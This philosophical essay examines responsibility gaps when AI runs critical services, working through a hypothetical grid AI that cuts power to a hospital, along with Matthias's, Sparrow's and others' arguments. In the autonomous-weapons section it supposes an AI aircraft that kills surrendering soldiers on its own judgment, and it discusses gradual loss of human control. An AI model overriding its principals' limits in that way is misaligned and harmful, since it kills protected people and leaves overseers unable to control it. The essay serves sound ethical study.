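# Responsibility gaps when AI systems run critical social functions

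## What responsibility is, and what it means to hand a social function to AI

A responsibility gap exists when an AI system causes a harm that someone should answer for, but no person or institution meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since argued about whether such gaps are real and what to do about them. The argument matters most when AI runs a critical social function, meaning a service that many people depend on and cannot easily replace, such as benefits, courts, power supply or defence.

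In a hypothetical case, a regional electricity utility must cut demand whenever supply falls short, and it has given an AI system the job of choosing which lines to disconnect. An outside developer built the system and trained it on years of grid data. The utility configured it and put it into service. A public regulator approved the arrangement and has the job of overseeing it. The system keeps adjusting itself to new data. One winter evening a large power station fails, and within seconds the system disconnects several lines, including one that feeds a hospital. The hospital's backup generator starts late and two patients die.

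Engineers later find that the utility had entered hospitals as high priority, but only as one factor among many. This hospital had spent most of the previous two weeks running on its own generators for maintenance tests, so its line looked almost idle, and the system lowered the hospital's priority. No one programmed or noticed that change. An operator in the control room had the authority to override the cut, but only eight seconds to do it.

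Who is responsible? Part of the difficulty lies in the word itself.

### The drunken captain

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart invented a story about a ship's captain to show how many things "responsible" can mean. The captain is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people suspect he is insane, but doctors find him responsible for his actions. He insists that the winter storms were responsible, but the courts hold him responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. In a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, Karin Boxer labels each use with one of Hart's four senses: role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.

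Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Hart understood "position" loosely enough to include two friends on a climbing trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. In the power case, the utility must keep supplying electricity to people who cannot do without it, the developer must deliver a system fit for that job, and the regulator must check on both. In *Role Responsibility*, Peter Cane (2016) argues that the role responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. On that view, a regulator can have duties without having a mind of its own, and its duty to monitor the system comes from its power to forbid it.

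Causal responsibility requires much less, and even a storm can have it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the failed power station, the generator tests, the system's ranking, the utility's decision to use the system and the operator's failure to override it all helped cause the deaths. Having helped cause the deaths makes a person only a candidate for blame. Porter and colleagues warn against assuming that the nearest human cause is the guilty party, because that person is often the one an organisation has placed beside the machine.

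The doctors found that the captain had capacity responsibility. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, describes this in Hart's work as the ability to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to direct one's own behaviour. The operator and the engineers have both. On the standard view, which Porter and colleagues adopt, the AI system is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. Philosophers disagree about what it lacks, and have proposed consciousness, understanding and the ability to act for its own reasons. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) adds that there is no point in blaming something that blame cannot affect, though the chapter leaves open whether this will always be true of machines.

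Liability responsibility, finally, is exposure to sanction, whether from a court or from other people's moral judgement.

On Hart's ship, all four senses of responsibility apply to one man. In the power case, they are split among different parties. The system picked the line but lacks the capacities of a responsible agent. The utility holds the role but did not pick the line. The operator has the capacities and was closest to the event, with eight seconds to act. People can therefore argue for a long time about who is responsible while all saying something true.

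### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually require two conditions for a person to deserve praise or blame for an action. The control condition is that the person could influence the outcome in a suitable way. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what the action might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

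The operator met the first condition, control, only nominally, because they had a button to press but too little time to understand what it would do. Porter and colleagues call it unfeasible to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds, and a control-room operator facing dozens of disconnected lines is in a similarly difficult position.

Knowledge is more complicated. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and her arm is broken. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse is weaker if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, because most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for it. The usual standard is therefore what a person could reasonably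 have foreseen, rather than what they did foresee.

Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some require John to have believed that this particular kind of injury might follow, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. The difference may decide the power case, even though it can seem minor in the gym case. No one at the utility could have predicted that two weeks of generator tests would push this hospital down the list, but anyone there could have predicted that a system for cutting off electricity would eventually cut off someone who badly needed it. The utility therefore has an excuse under the stricter requirement but may well have none under the looser one.

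The utility's responsibility also depends on what it should have found out. If any careful utility would have made hospital protection an absolute rule, or checked each week how the rankings had moved, then this utility's ignorance resembles John's after he threw away the booklet. If no known test would have revealed the problem, the utility has a much better excuse.

### Handing over the function

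People who dislike the results of most software can stop using it, but they cannot opt out of a critical function. A hospital cannot switch power grids in an evening, a welfare claimant has no second office to try, and a defendant does not choose the court. Most of the people who bear the risk of such a system never agreed to it.

The utility in the example is a controller, meaning a body with authority to deploy, configure or withdraw an AI system, whether or not it can steer the system in practice. Four features can leave a controller with authority over a system it cannot steer, and they undermine different conditions of responsibility.

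A system is unpredictable when its behaviour keeps changing as it takes in new data, so that last year's tests are a poor guide to what it will do tonight. It is opaque when the people who use it, and sometimes those who designed it, cannot tell why it produced a given result. Both weaken knowledge. Opacity can also have commercial causes, as when a developer understands its product but keeps the details secret. Speed weakens control, as the operator found, and so does the harm that stopping a system can cause. The utility could in principle switch its system off, but during a shortage someone or something has to choose which lines to cut. If the staff who once did this by hand have gone, switching off might black out far more than one hospital.

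All of these features come in degrees, and only the first is closely tied to learning machines. A large bureaucracy with no computers can also be opaque and very disruptive to stop.

### Blame, answerability, accountability, liability

Suppose someone at the utility does meet the conditions. Several different things might then follow, and people often run them together.

Answerability, the mildest kind of responsibility, means being open to a justified demand to explain one's reasons. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, regards the ability to give such an explanation as the most basic form of responsibility. On his account, a person can justify an action by arguing that it was right, all things considered, or excuse it by conceding that it was not but giving good reasons for the state of mind, such as fear or confusion, that led to it. A utility manager who explains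 that the old manual procedure cut off hospitals more often is offering a justification. Neither answer presupposes guilt, and someone answerable for an action may turn out to have acted well.

Blame goes further, as a response to someone judged responsible for doing wrong. Much of the modern discussion starts from P.F. Strawson, who in 1962 tied blame to feelings such as resentment. His central observation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, is that people react quite differently to the same injury depending on whether it came from an accident or from contempt. They resent the attitude behind the act. Blame therefore fits the power case awkwardly, because the hospital's line dropped down a list without anyone holding any attitude towards the hospital.

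Accountability belongs to institutions as much as to individuals. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which one party, the actor, must explain and defend what it did to another party, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal, and he avoids the word "sanction" partly so as not to exclude ombudsmen, who often get results without any power to punish. Transparency alone is not accountability. If the utility had posted the system's complete logs online the next morning, it would not have accounted to anyone until a particular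 body could question it about them.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it often requires fault. In negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm by the breach. But Porter and colleagues point out that the law also has strict liability, which does not require fault, and that an employer can be liable for wrongs its employees commit. A court could therefore order someone to pay the patients' families even though nobody deserved blame. Whether such an order would close a responsibility gap or only compensate people for it depends on what one thinks responsibility is for.

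### Four gaps

If responsibility takes several forms, there can be several kinds of responsibility gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four, and the power case could involve any or all of them.

Matthias had in mind the culpability gap, in which something goes avoidably wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The developer could not foresee the generator tests, the utility could not see how the ranking was produced, and the operator ran out of time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this matters for practical as well as moral reasons: people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to be compensated, and the public, with no proper target for its anger, may turn on a scapegoat. They say such gaps existed before AI. In companies and bureaucracies, they already arose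 from the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to one another what they are doing. One example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI system's diagnosis. In the power case, the hospital's director calls the control room to ask why the power is off, and the operator is willing to answer but does not know.

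Public accountability, in Bovens's sense, is the duty of public agents to explain themselves to a forum. It suffers when automated systems shift much of the discretion over individual cases from officials, who could at least defend their decisions before a committee, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. In the invented case, a developer's model determines the order in which a region loses power in an emergency, which is a political question. A parliamentary committee that summons the utility's chief executive may learn only that the details are confidential. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to cope with "many hands", where many people contribute to an outcome. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the rest, or work out what each individual contributed. He finds the last approach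 the fairest, but it is also the one a secret model obstructs most.

The active responsibility gap concerns duties that people hold before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two forms of it. Some people do not realise they have the duty. An engineer at the developer, for example, may believe that the job is to minimise total outage minutes and that hospitals are the utility's concern. Others know they have the duty but lack the training to act on it, or the courage to do so under pressure from their superiors.

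This classification is broad, perhaps too broad for a single name. Only the culpability gap closely matches the definition of a responsibility gap as a harm that no one meets the conditions to answer for. An active responsibility gap can exist for years without any harm, and the engineer who never thought about hospitals may be blameworthy for that omission. Still, the four gaps contribute to one another, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that better explanations or new liability rules will be enough alone. They favour designing for meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands it.

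### Gap, accident or evasion

Sometimes no one is to blame for a harm, and this leaves no responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a careful scientist who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths but is not to blame for them. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller extend this idea to AI by comparing it to bridges, which occasionally collapse with nobody culpable. Society accepts this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is about what it means for a system that rewrites its own priorities.

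A gap therefore differs from a blameless accident in that someone *ought* to answer for it, and that can be hard to establish. One rough test is to imagine a person in the machine's place. If a human dispatcher had cut off the hospital because its line looked idle, most people would call it careless and expect the dispatcher to answer for it, but they would expect no one to answer if lightning had struck the line. The test is imperfect because it assumes that a decision calls for an answer whoever or whatever makes it, and someone who sees the system as a complicated fuse will reject that assumption.

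A responsible person may also exist but go unidentified. The same chapter compares this to stepping in chewing gum that somebody dropped. That person deserves a reprimand but is long gone. The chapter also discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had left the doors open, no one had checked them, and the design was also faulty. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was deciding how much responsibility each one bore. The obstacle in both examples is not knowing who did what, whereas in a true gap an investigator could know everything and still find no one responsible.

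Other people deliberately arrange to escape notice. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, use the term agency laundering for hiding one's own responsibility by having a process or machine make the decision and using it to deflect demands to account for it. The power case would be an example if a trial run six months earlier had disconnected a dialysis clinic, a manager had read the report, and the utility had gone ahead because the system saved money, then had its spokesman explain after the deaths that the algorithm made the decision. There would be no responsibility gap in that case, because the manager had both the knowledge and the power to act on it.

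This version looks exactly like the original to the patients' families. The evidence that would distinguish the two consists of test reports, configuration records and internal messages, nearly all of which belong to the utility and the developer.

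## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does

A manager who read the trial report and went ahead anyway is easy to blame. It is harder to show that the innocent version of the story can also happen, in which investigators read every document, question everyone involved, and correctly conclude that nobody is responsible for the two deaths. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make such outcomes unavoidable. Much of the later debate starts from his argument, even among philosophers who think it fails.

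### From the candle to the learning machine

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. People hold the operator responsible for the results when a machine does what its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it does something else. The operating manual sets this boundary by describing what the machine will do. The description lets the operator control the machine, and an operator who then switches it on takes over responsibility along with control. A written manual is not always needed. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a person who burns the house down while using one properly is fully responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

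Machines that learn on the job upset this arrangement. In numbered form, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator what the machine will do.
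3. A machine that changes its own rules in use can behave in ways that no manual describes and that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, so neither has enough control over what it does.
4. Society cannot realistically give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.
5. Learning machines will therefore cause harms for which nobody can justly take the blame, and as their use spreads there will be more of them.

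The case for the gap rests on the earlier steps. The fourth step rules out the easy way to avoid it, which is to do without the machines. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* therefore presents the argument as a dilemma in which we either accept both the machines and the gap or do without both. Matthias thinks only accepting both is realistic.

He supports the third step with a short history of programming. The traditional programmer wrote and could inspect every line, and was rightly to blame for every error. In a neural network, what the system has learned is spread across a large set of numerical weights that no one can read. Engineers can test the network, but they cannot look up what it has learned or failed to learn. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, departs further from traditional programming because the system may experiment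 while in use. It has to try things that turn out badly to find out what works, so its designer must permit errors instead of removing them.

Not every AI system keeps learning in use. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) describes the learned weights of AI systems as fixed. A court that uses such a system does not have to worry that it will change its own weights, but the weights are just as unreadable, and the next defendant may be unlike anyone in the tests. The third step of the argument is strongest for machines that keep learning, like the one in the power case. For other systems, the step has to rely on their opacity and on the variety of situations in which they are used.

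### The elevator and the cancer test

One of Matthias's examples is a learning system that runs the elevators in an office tower. It adapts to the traffic, and one day it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this wait. The manufacturer might even have a mathematical proof that the system will eventually minimize the overall waiting time.

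That proof is a weaker defence than it looks, because it concerns the *overall* wait. Suppose that fetching the executive would delay forty other people by a minute each. Leaving the executive to wait half an hour would then add less to the total, so a system that had reached its goal perfectly might do that. The manufacturer chose this goal, rather than leaving the system to learn it, and could have added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes, whatever the effect on the total. Matthias's excuse covers the mistakes a machine makes on the way to its goal, but not harms that follow from the goal itself.

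Matthias also discusses a real system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. It is meant for places such as poor rural areas with no experienced pathologist. The designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A false alarm does not directly threaten anyone's life, but it can do serious financial and emotional damage to a healthy person. Matthias thinks that if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand, it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for this damage, because the programmer made the system err on the less dangerous side.

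Matthias rejects the obvious remedy, which is to have a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He argues in a footnote that the machine exists for places where there is no expert, and that nobody would need it if every machine could have an expert beside it.

This argument answers the proposal that someone check everything, but it is weaker against a partial check. The errors at issue are false alarms, so the clinic could send only the positive slides to a pathologist in the city, who would not have to read the others. Many doctors also use diagnostic AI themselves, which raises a different problem. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes how a system may produce a cancer diagnosis without the doctor knowing how it got there or how anyone could have prevented a mistake. The doctor can order another test, but cannot follow the machine's reasoning and find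 the flaw in it.

It is also unclear why Matthias's examples are gaps at all. In one footnote, he describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute radio delay. The vehicle falls into a hole. He says nobody is responsible and sees no problem in that, because society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost. Yet in another footnote he similarly says that society has decided to use the cancer system, a risky technology, because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. If the false alarm is like the lost vehicle, it is an accident, and no responsibility is missing. To get a gap, Matthias needs the further claim that someone *ought* to answer for the harm. He appeals to society's sense of justice, but he says little about why justice requires a responsible person for the false alarm and not for the lost vehicle.

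### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007) supplies the missing claim, at least for war, in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI understood the situation and acted for reasons, not because of a malfunction. Perhaps it judged that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

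Sparrow holds that an army may fight only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. It owes its enemies at least that much, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Occasional accidents are regrettable failures to meet this standard, but a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible violates it by its nature.

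The programmers have two defences. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it into battle accepted that risk. And if the weapon is truly autonomous, it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The military prefers to hold responsible the officer who ordered the weapon's deployment. Artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who gave the order to fire remains responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the autonomous weapons of his day. He thinks it breaks down as weapons begin to choose their own targets, because the officer would then be held responsible for the weapon's choice.

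The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The machine's suffering would have to move people enough that they would feel they had seriously wronged it if they punished it and later found it innocent. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would no longer spare the army's soldiers, because the machine would count as a soldier too.

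Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices, so the commander does not control what the child does, but the child cannot bear full responsibility for it either. Sparrow expects machines to remain more than tools but less than moral agents for the foreseeable future. He thinks requiring a human to approve each strike would help for a while, but that the speed of combat and the vulnerability of communication links will push armies to drop the requirement.

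Sparrow and Matthias share most of their premises but draw opposite conclusions. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow thinks armies must not use autonomous weapons unless someone can be held responsible for what they do.

The child soldier may be the wrong example for Sparrow's purpose, however. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses a similar case to argue the opposite. If an officer arms a child and the child kills civilians, most people will hold the officer responsible. The officer's lack of control over the child is hardly a defence, because it is a large part of why arming the child was wrong. Sparrow's own principle supports a similar conclusion. If no one may use a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for its killings, then a commander who knowingly uses one does wrong,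 and has full control over that decision. The commander is therefore guilty of making the massacre possible, even though he or she may not be guilty of the massacre itself.

### Blameless, or indirectly someone's fault

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, turn this thought into a general objection. They argue that no one is to blame for some of the harms machines cause, and that these cases involve no responsibility gap. When blame is appropriate, they say, it falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators.

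Drunk driving is the standard example of indirect blame. The driver cannot steer properly at the moment of the crash, but could have made sure, while still sober, not to drive. *Artificial agents* (2024) extends the idea to cases in which one person is to blame for what another did. Someone who sabotages a car may well be responsible for the crash, although somebody else was driving. In the same way, a self-driving car's accident may be the fault of negligent engineers who were not present. This also answers the worry that companies will use machines to escape blame, because anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

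Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, yet no human can receive it. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to assign it, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

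The argument does seem to defeat the definition it attacks, but other definitions can survive it. Suppose a man dies penniless, owing money to his neighbour. The neighbour ought to have the money, though no one is left who can pay it. These claims are consistent because "ought" here describes how things should be, without requiring anyone to do the impossible. Sparrow's demand uses "ought" in the same way. The relatives of the dead soldiers ought to have someone who can answer to them, whether or not anyone can.

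Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reject asking how people would judge a human who had done the same thing. Sparrow relies on this comparison when he says that a human would face a war crimes charge, and so does the test of imagining a human dispatcher who cuts off a hospital. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if a machine has no grasp of moral reasons, it is better compared to a young child, whom people do not blame. This criticism is fair, although when a young child starts a fire, people usually ask which adult left the matches out. Anyone who accepts the comparison would therefore not blame the machine and would look instead at the adults involved, which is where Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think attention belongs.

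Their dilemma leaves no third option, since either someone is to blame or no one is. It is still an open question whether a blameless harm is always merely an accident. They think it is, and that the real problem is what they call a control gap, where a machine has less control than it morally should. But someone might accept that nobody at the utility was at fault and still think that the patients' families have a claim on the utility that they would not have if lightning had caused the harm.

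The philosopher Christian List says there is no guarantee that all the human responsibility together will match what people would assign to a person who had done the same thing. An engineer who skips one test commits a small fault, but the harm may be as large as two deaths. The same mismatch between fault and harm arises when drivers glance at their phones, since most get home safely but a few kill someone. This mismatch existed long before learning machines, and it is not obvious that any responsibility is missing when it occurs.

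### Changing the idea of responsibility, or the idea of a gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the gap on other grounds. He opposes both the pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI systems, and the optimists who try to bridge the gap, because both groups assume that it exists. His reasons concern what people are doing when they hold one another responsible. In a passage that *Find the Gap* quotes, he writes that people call others to account "not necessarily because they deserve to suffer", but very often to help them learn from their mistakes and to discourage them from repeating the harm. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* similarly treats reactions such as disappointment, and the demand for reasons, as ways of locating responsibility.

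All of this can go on after the hospital deaths. The families can question the utility, demand changes, and check whether it makes them. *Find the Gap* points out that the people who design and use the machine, unlike the machine itself, can appreciate moral reasons and do better next time.

That is a good reason to keep asking questions, but whether it also shows that there is no gap depends on what responsibility is. If responsibility is essentially a practice that people adapt to their purposes, they can adapt it to learning machines, and there need not be a gap. If people must already be responsible, through having had control and knowledge, before anyone can fairly blame them, then blaming a faultless engineer is unjust, even though it may be useful. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the disagreement about AI to this much older dispute over how far a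 theory of responsibility should rest on reactions such as resentment. Philosophers have not settled the older dispute, so their disagreement about machines is not surprising.

Tigard's argument supports answerability better than it supports culpability. A utility can owe the families an explanation even if no one there deserves blame, and most of the purposes he lists require only that whoever receives the complaint can respond to it.

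Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, reviews philosophers' various definitions and concludes that the concept is defective. He would divide it into an *epistemic responsibility gap*, which is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment*, in which control is wrongly distributed. The operator with an override button and eight seconds to use it looks like a good example of the second.

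The division would help an investigator, because the two problems need different remedies. If nobody can find out who ignored a warning, the organisation needs better records. If the person with the button has no time to press it, the organisation needs to redesign the job, because better records would not protect the next patient. But under the new vocabulary, the person who dropped the chewing gum and walked away appears to be an example of a responsibility gap, although *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers that person as a contrast to one. The case that troubled Matthias, in which investigators know everything and nobody is at fault, no longer has a name. This would not matter if such cases were impossible, but the incoherence argument does not prove that they are.

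### Who pressed the start button?

Several recent papers take a shorter route. An AI system cannot be responsible for anything, they argue, so responsibility has to stay with people.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, asks whether a machine will act without somebody pressing the start button. He imagines a fully automated car factory where a person's only task is to press the button that starts each production cycle. In a normal cycle, it is reasonable to say that this person is responsible for the finished car. In another cycle, a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute out of other parts instead of halting. The car they build differs significantly from the design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this. In his view, they executed a program that allowed for such adaptation from the beginning.

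But he also says that making the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for the altered car "may be too much", since that person could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. This is Matthias's own point. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* separates the two claims that Matthias's argument needs, that self-learning systems cannot be morally responsible and that in certain situations no human can justly be held responsible either. The start-button argument supports the first claim but does not refute the second. A machine's inability to bear responsibility does not make a human responsible, just as sailors do not become responsible for a storm because the storm cannot be.

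Sarma also concludes that AI systems are instruments, but for a different reason. Sarma argues that an agent must have some boundaries it will not trade away for anything, and must stop when it is about to cross one. Developers train many language models by having people rank the models' answers, then rewarding the models for producing the kind people prefer. This training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. A system that only maximises a score can attach a large penalty to crossing a boundary, but it cannot treat crossing it as forbidden.

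If that is right, only people can be accountable, but they may not always be. Sarma worries that professionals who must check large numbers of AI outputs against performance targets could gradually turn into box-tickers. On that account, people can lose their capacity for accountability too, which seems to open a responsibility gap.

Unlike the other two papers, *Responsibility Before Freedom* gives a reason why responsibility should pass to a human. It argues that nothing can have the freedom to act unless it can recognise the same freedom in others and face blame for violating their rights. Machines fail this test, so a machine may act only on a right that its user has granted it. It seems natural to add that people who let something act in their name must answer for how it acts. This principle fits a utility that chose a system for its own purposes, but it fits the operator badly, because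 the operator did not choose the system and found it already running in the control room.

A minority rejects the shared premise that machines cannot deserve blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that they can. Even if a machine could deserve blame, the people who built it might deserve some too, so the question of their responsibility would remain.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Most of these disputes are about what a person has to foresee to be responsible. Nobody at Matthias's elevator company could have known that this executive would be stuck on that floor on that day, but they could have known that an elevator that learns by trial and error will sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and dismisses it. He says that even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, that is a statistical fact and not a guarantee against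 error, so it is no use in deciding who is responsible.

But people are often held responsible for statistical risks. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment and could not have known that a seizure would come on that trip, but knew that one might come and what might happen if it did, and chose to drive. The chapter argues that this is enough for responsibility. It takes the same view of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of a person who sets off in a self-driving car, since the kinds of accident these machines can cause are limited and familiar.

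The example is convincing, but foresight cannot be the whole reason the driver with epilepsy is to blame. Every driver knows driving can kill someone. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck foresaw that kind of harm as clearly as the driver with epilepsy did, but few people would blame the lorry driver. The difference is that the driver with epilepsy ran an unusually large risk and could perhaps have taken a taxi.

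Someone who foresaw a kind of harm cannot plead ignorance just because they did not foresee the particular harm that occurred. They can still argue that the risk was worth taking and that they took proper precautions, and if both claims are true, they are not to blame.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that even the careful lorry driver is answerable for the child's death. The driver caused a type of harm that all drivers have a duty to guard against, and therefore owes the child's parents an account of what happened and what care the driver took. Shrugging the death off as bad luck would be callous. In an accident with an autonomous vehicle, the same reasoning can apply to engineers, testers, compliance officers and users, so Kiener speaks of an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. But this is responsibility in the sense of answerability, and if all of these people were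 careful, there is still no one to blame.

Whether a manufacturer can be excused for not foreseeing a harm depends on how broadly the kind of harm is described. "Something will go wrong" is true of every machine and would leave no manufacturer with an excuse, while a description specific enough to mention the generator tests would excuse everyone. A workable middle course is to ask whether foreseeing the harm as described would have suggested a precaution.

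Designers can guard against harm without predicting what a machine will learn. In another of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Even if no engineer at the company had thought of galloping, anyone can foresee that a robot moving around a family home might hit a child, and a speed limit would have made the collision much less dangerous however the robot learned to walk. Similarly, a maximum waiting time would limit the harm in the elevator case, and an absolute rule against disconnecting hospitals would limit it in the power grid case.

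### What survives

Matthias was right that learning machines break the old way of assigning responsibility. A utility cannot look up in a manual what its system will do next winter, and neither the utility nor the developer can answer for each of the system's choices as a person answers for how they use a candle. But he was wrong to infer that they cannot answer for the harm it causes, because they chose its goal and limits and decided to put it in charge.

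A smaller gap remains, because sometimes even a careful developer and a careful deployer could not have foreseen the *kind* of harm that occurred. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which otherwise argues against the gap, accepts that there may be one in such cases. But this excuse does not last long, because once a system has caused a new kind of harm and the harm has become widely known, the next organisation to suffer the same failure should have known about it.

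A harm is harder to classify when its kind was foreseeable, the risk was reasonable, and everyone took proper care. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it an accident. Those who think someone ought to answer for it will call it a responsibility gap, and some philosophers who agree that it is a gap see no harm, or even some value, in leaving it open.

The fourth step of Matthias's argument, that society cannot give up these machines, has received less attention than it deserves. He offers little evidence for it beyond observing that most citizens would not accept going without things like traffic control and automated diagnosis. Society could also keep the machines but limit their learning. A utility, for example, could train its system on past data and stop it from learning once it is in service, though this would make it somewhat less efficient. But where Matthias is right, the case for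 indirect blame is weaker, because it depends on an earlier decision that someone could have made differently. The driver with epilepsy could have taken a taxi. The utility also had an alternative when it bought its system, because it still employed people who knew how to cut the lines by hand. Ten years later, its managers may no longer have anyone who knows how to do this.

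## Why control is harder to keep once society depends on the system

Suppose the utility in the invented power case keeps its system for ten years. In the first winter, the old dispatchers are still in the control room and can take over the same evening if the system goes wrong. The system is faster than the dispatchers and usually better, so the utility does not replace those who retire. By the fifth year, the remaining dispatchers have not handled a shortage themselves since the system arrived, and the emergency manual lists substations that no longer exist. Other organisations have also come to depend on the system. Factories buy cheap electricity on the condition that the system can disconnect them at a second's notice, and the neighbouring utility relies on its forecasts. By the tenth year, returning to manual control would take eighteen months of hiring and training, and would probably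 cause more blackouts than the system ever has.

The utility gave up control without anyone deciding to, through a series of sensible decisions about vacancies and contracts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes similar pressures across the whole economy. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not. People stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, so a skill can become scarce before machines are ready to replace it. And the more widely others use AI systems, the greater the disadvantage of doing without them. A utility with a regional monopoly has no competitors, but its regulator wants lower prices, and few people will train for years as dispatchers if they expect the job to disappear.

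Society can come to depend on an AI system simply because it works well. In a large Swedish trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. Results like these give hospitals a strong reason to adopt the system. But if a hospital then employs fewer radiologists, it will no longer have enough of them to go back to the old method.

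The remaining staff may lose their skills, but this is less certain. Sánchez also reports a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Something else may also have changed between the two periods. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, and the inexperienced ones did slightly better after, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few doctors, the trial cannot rule out a modest loss.

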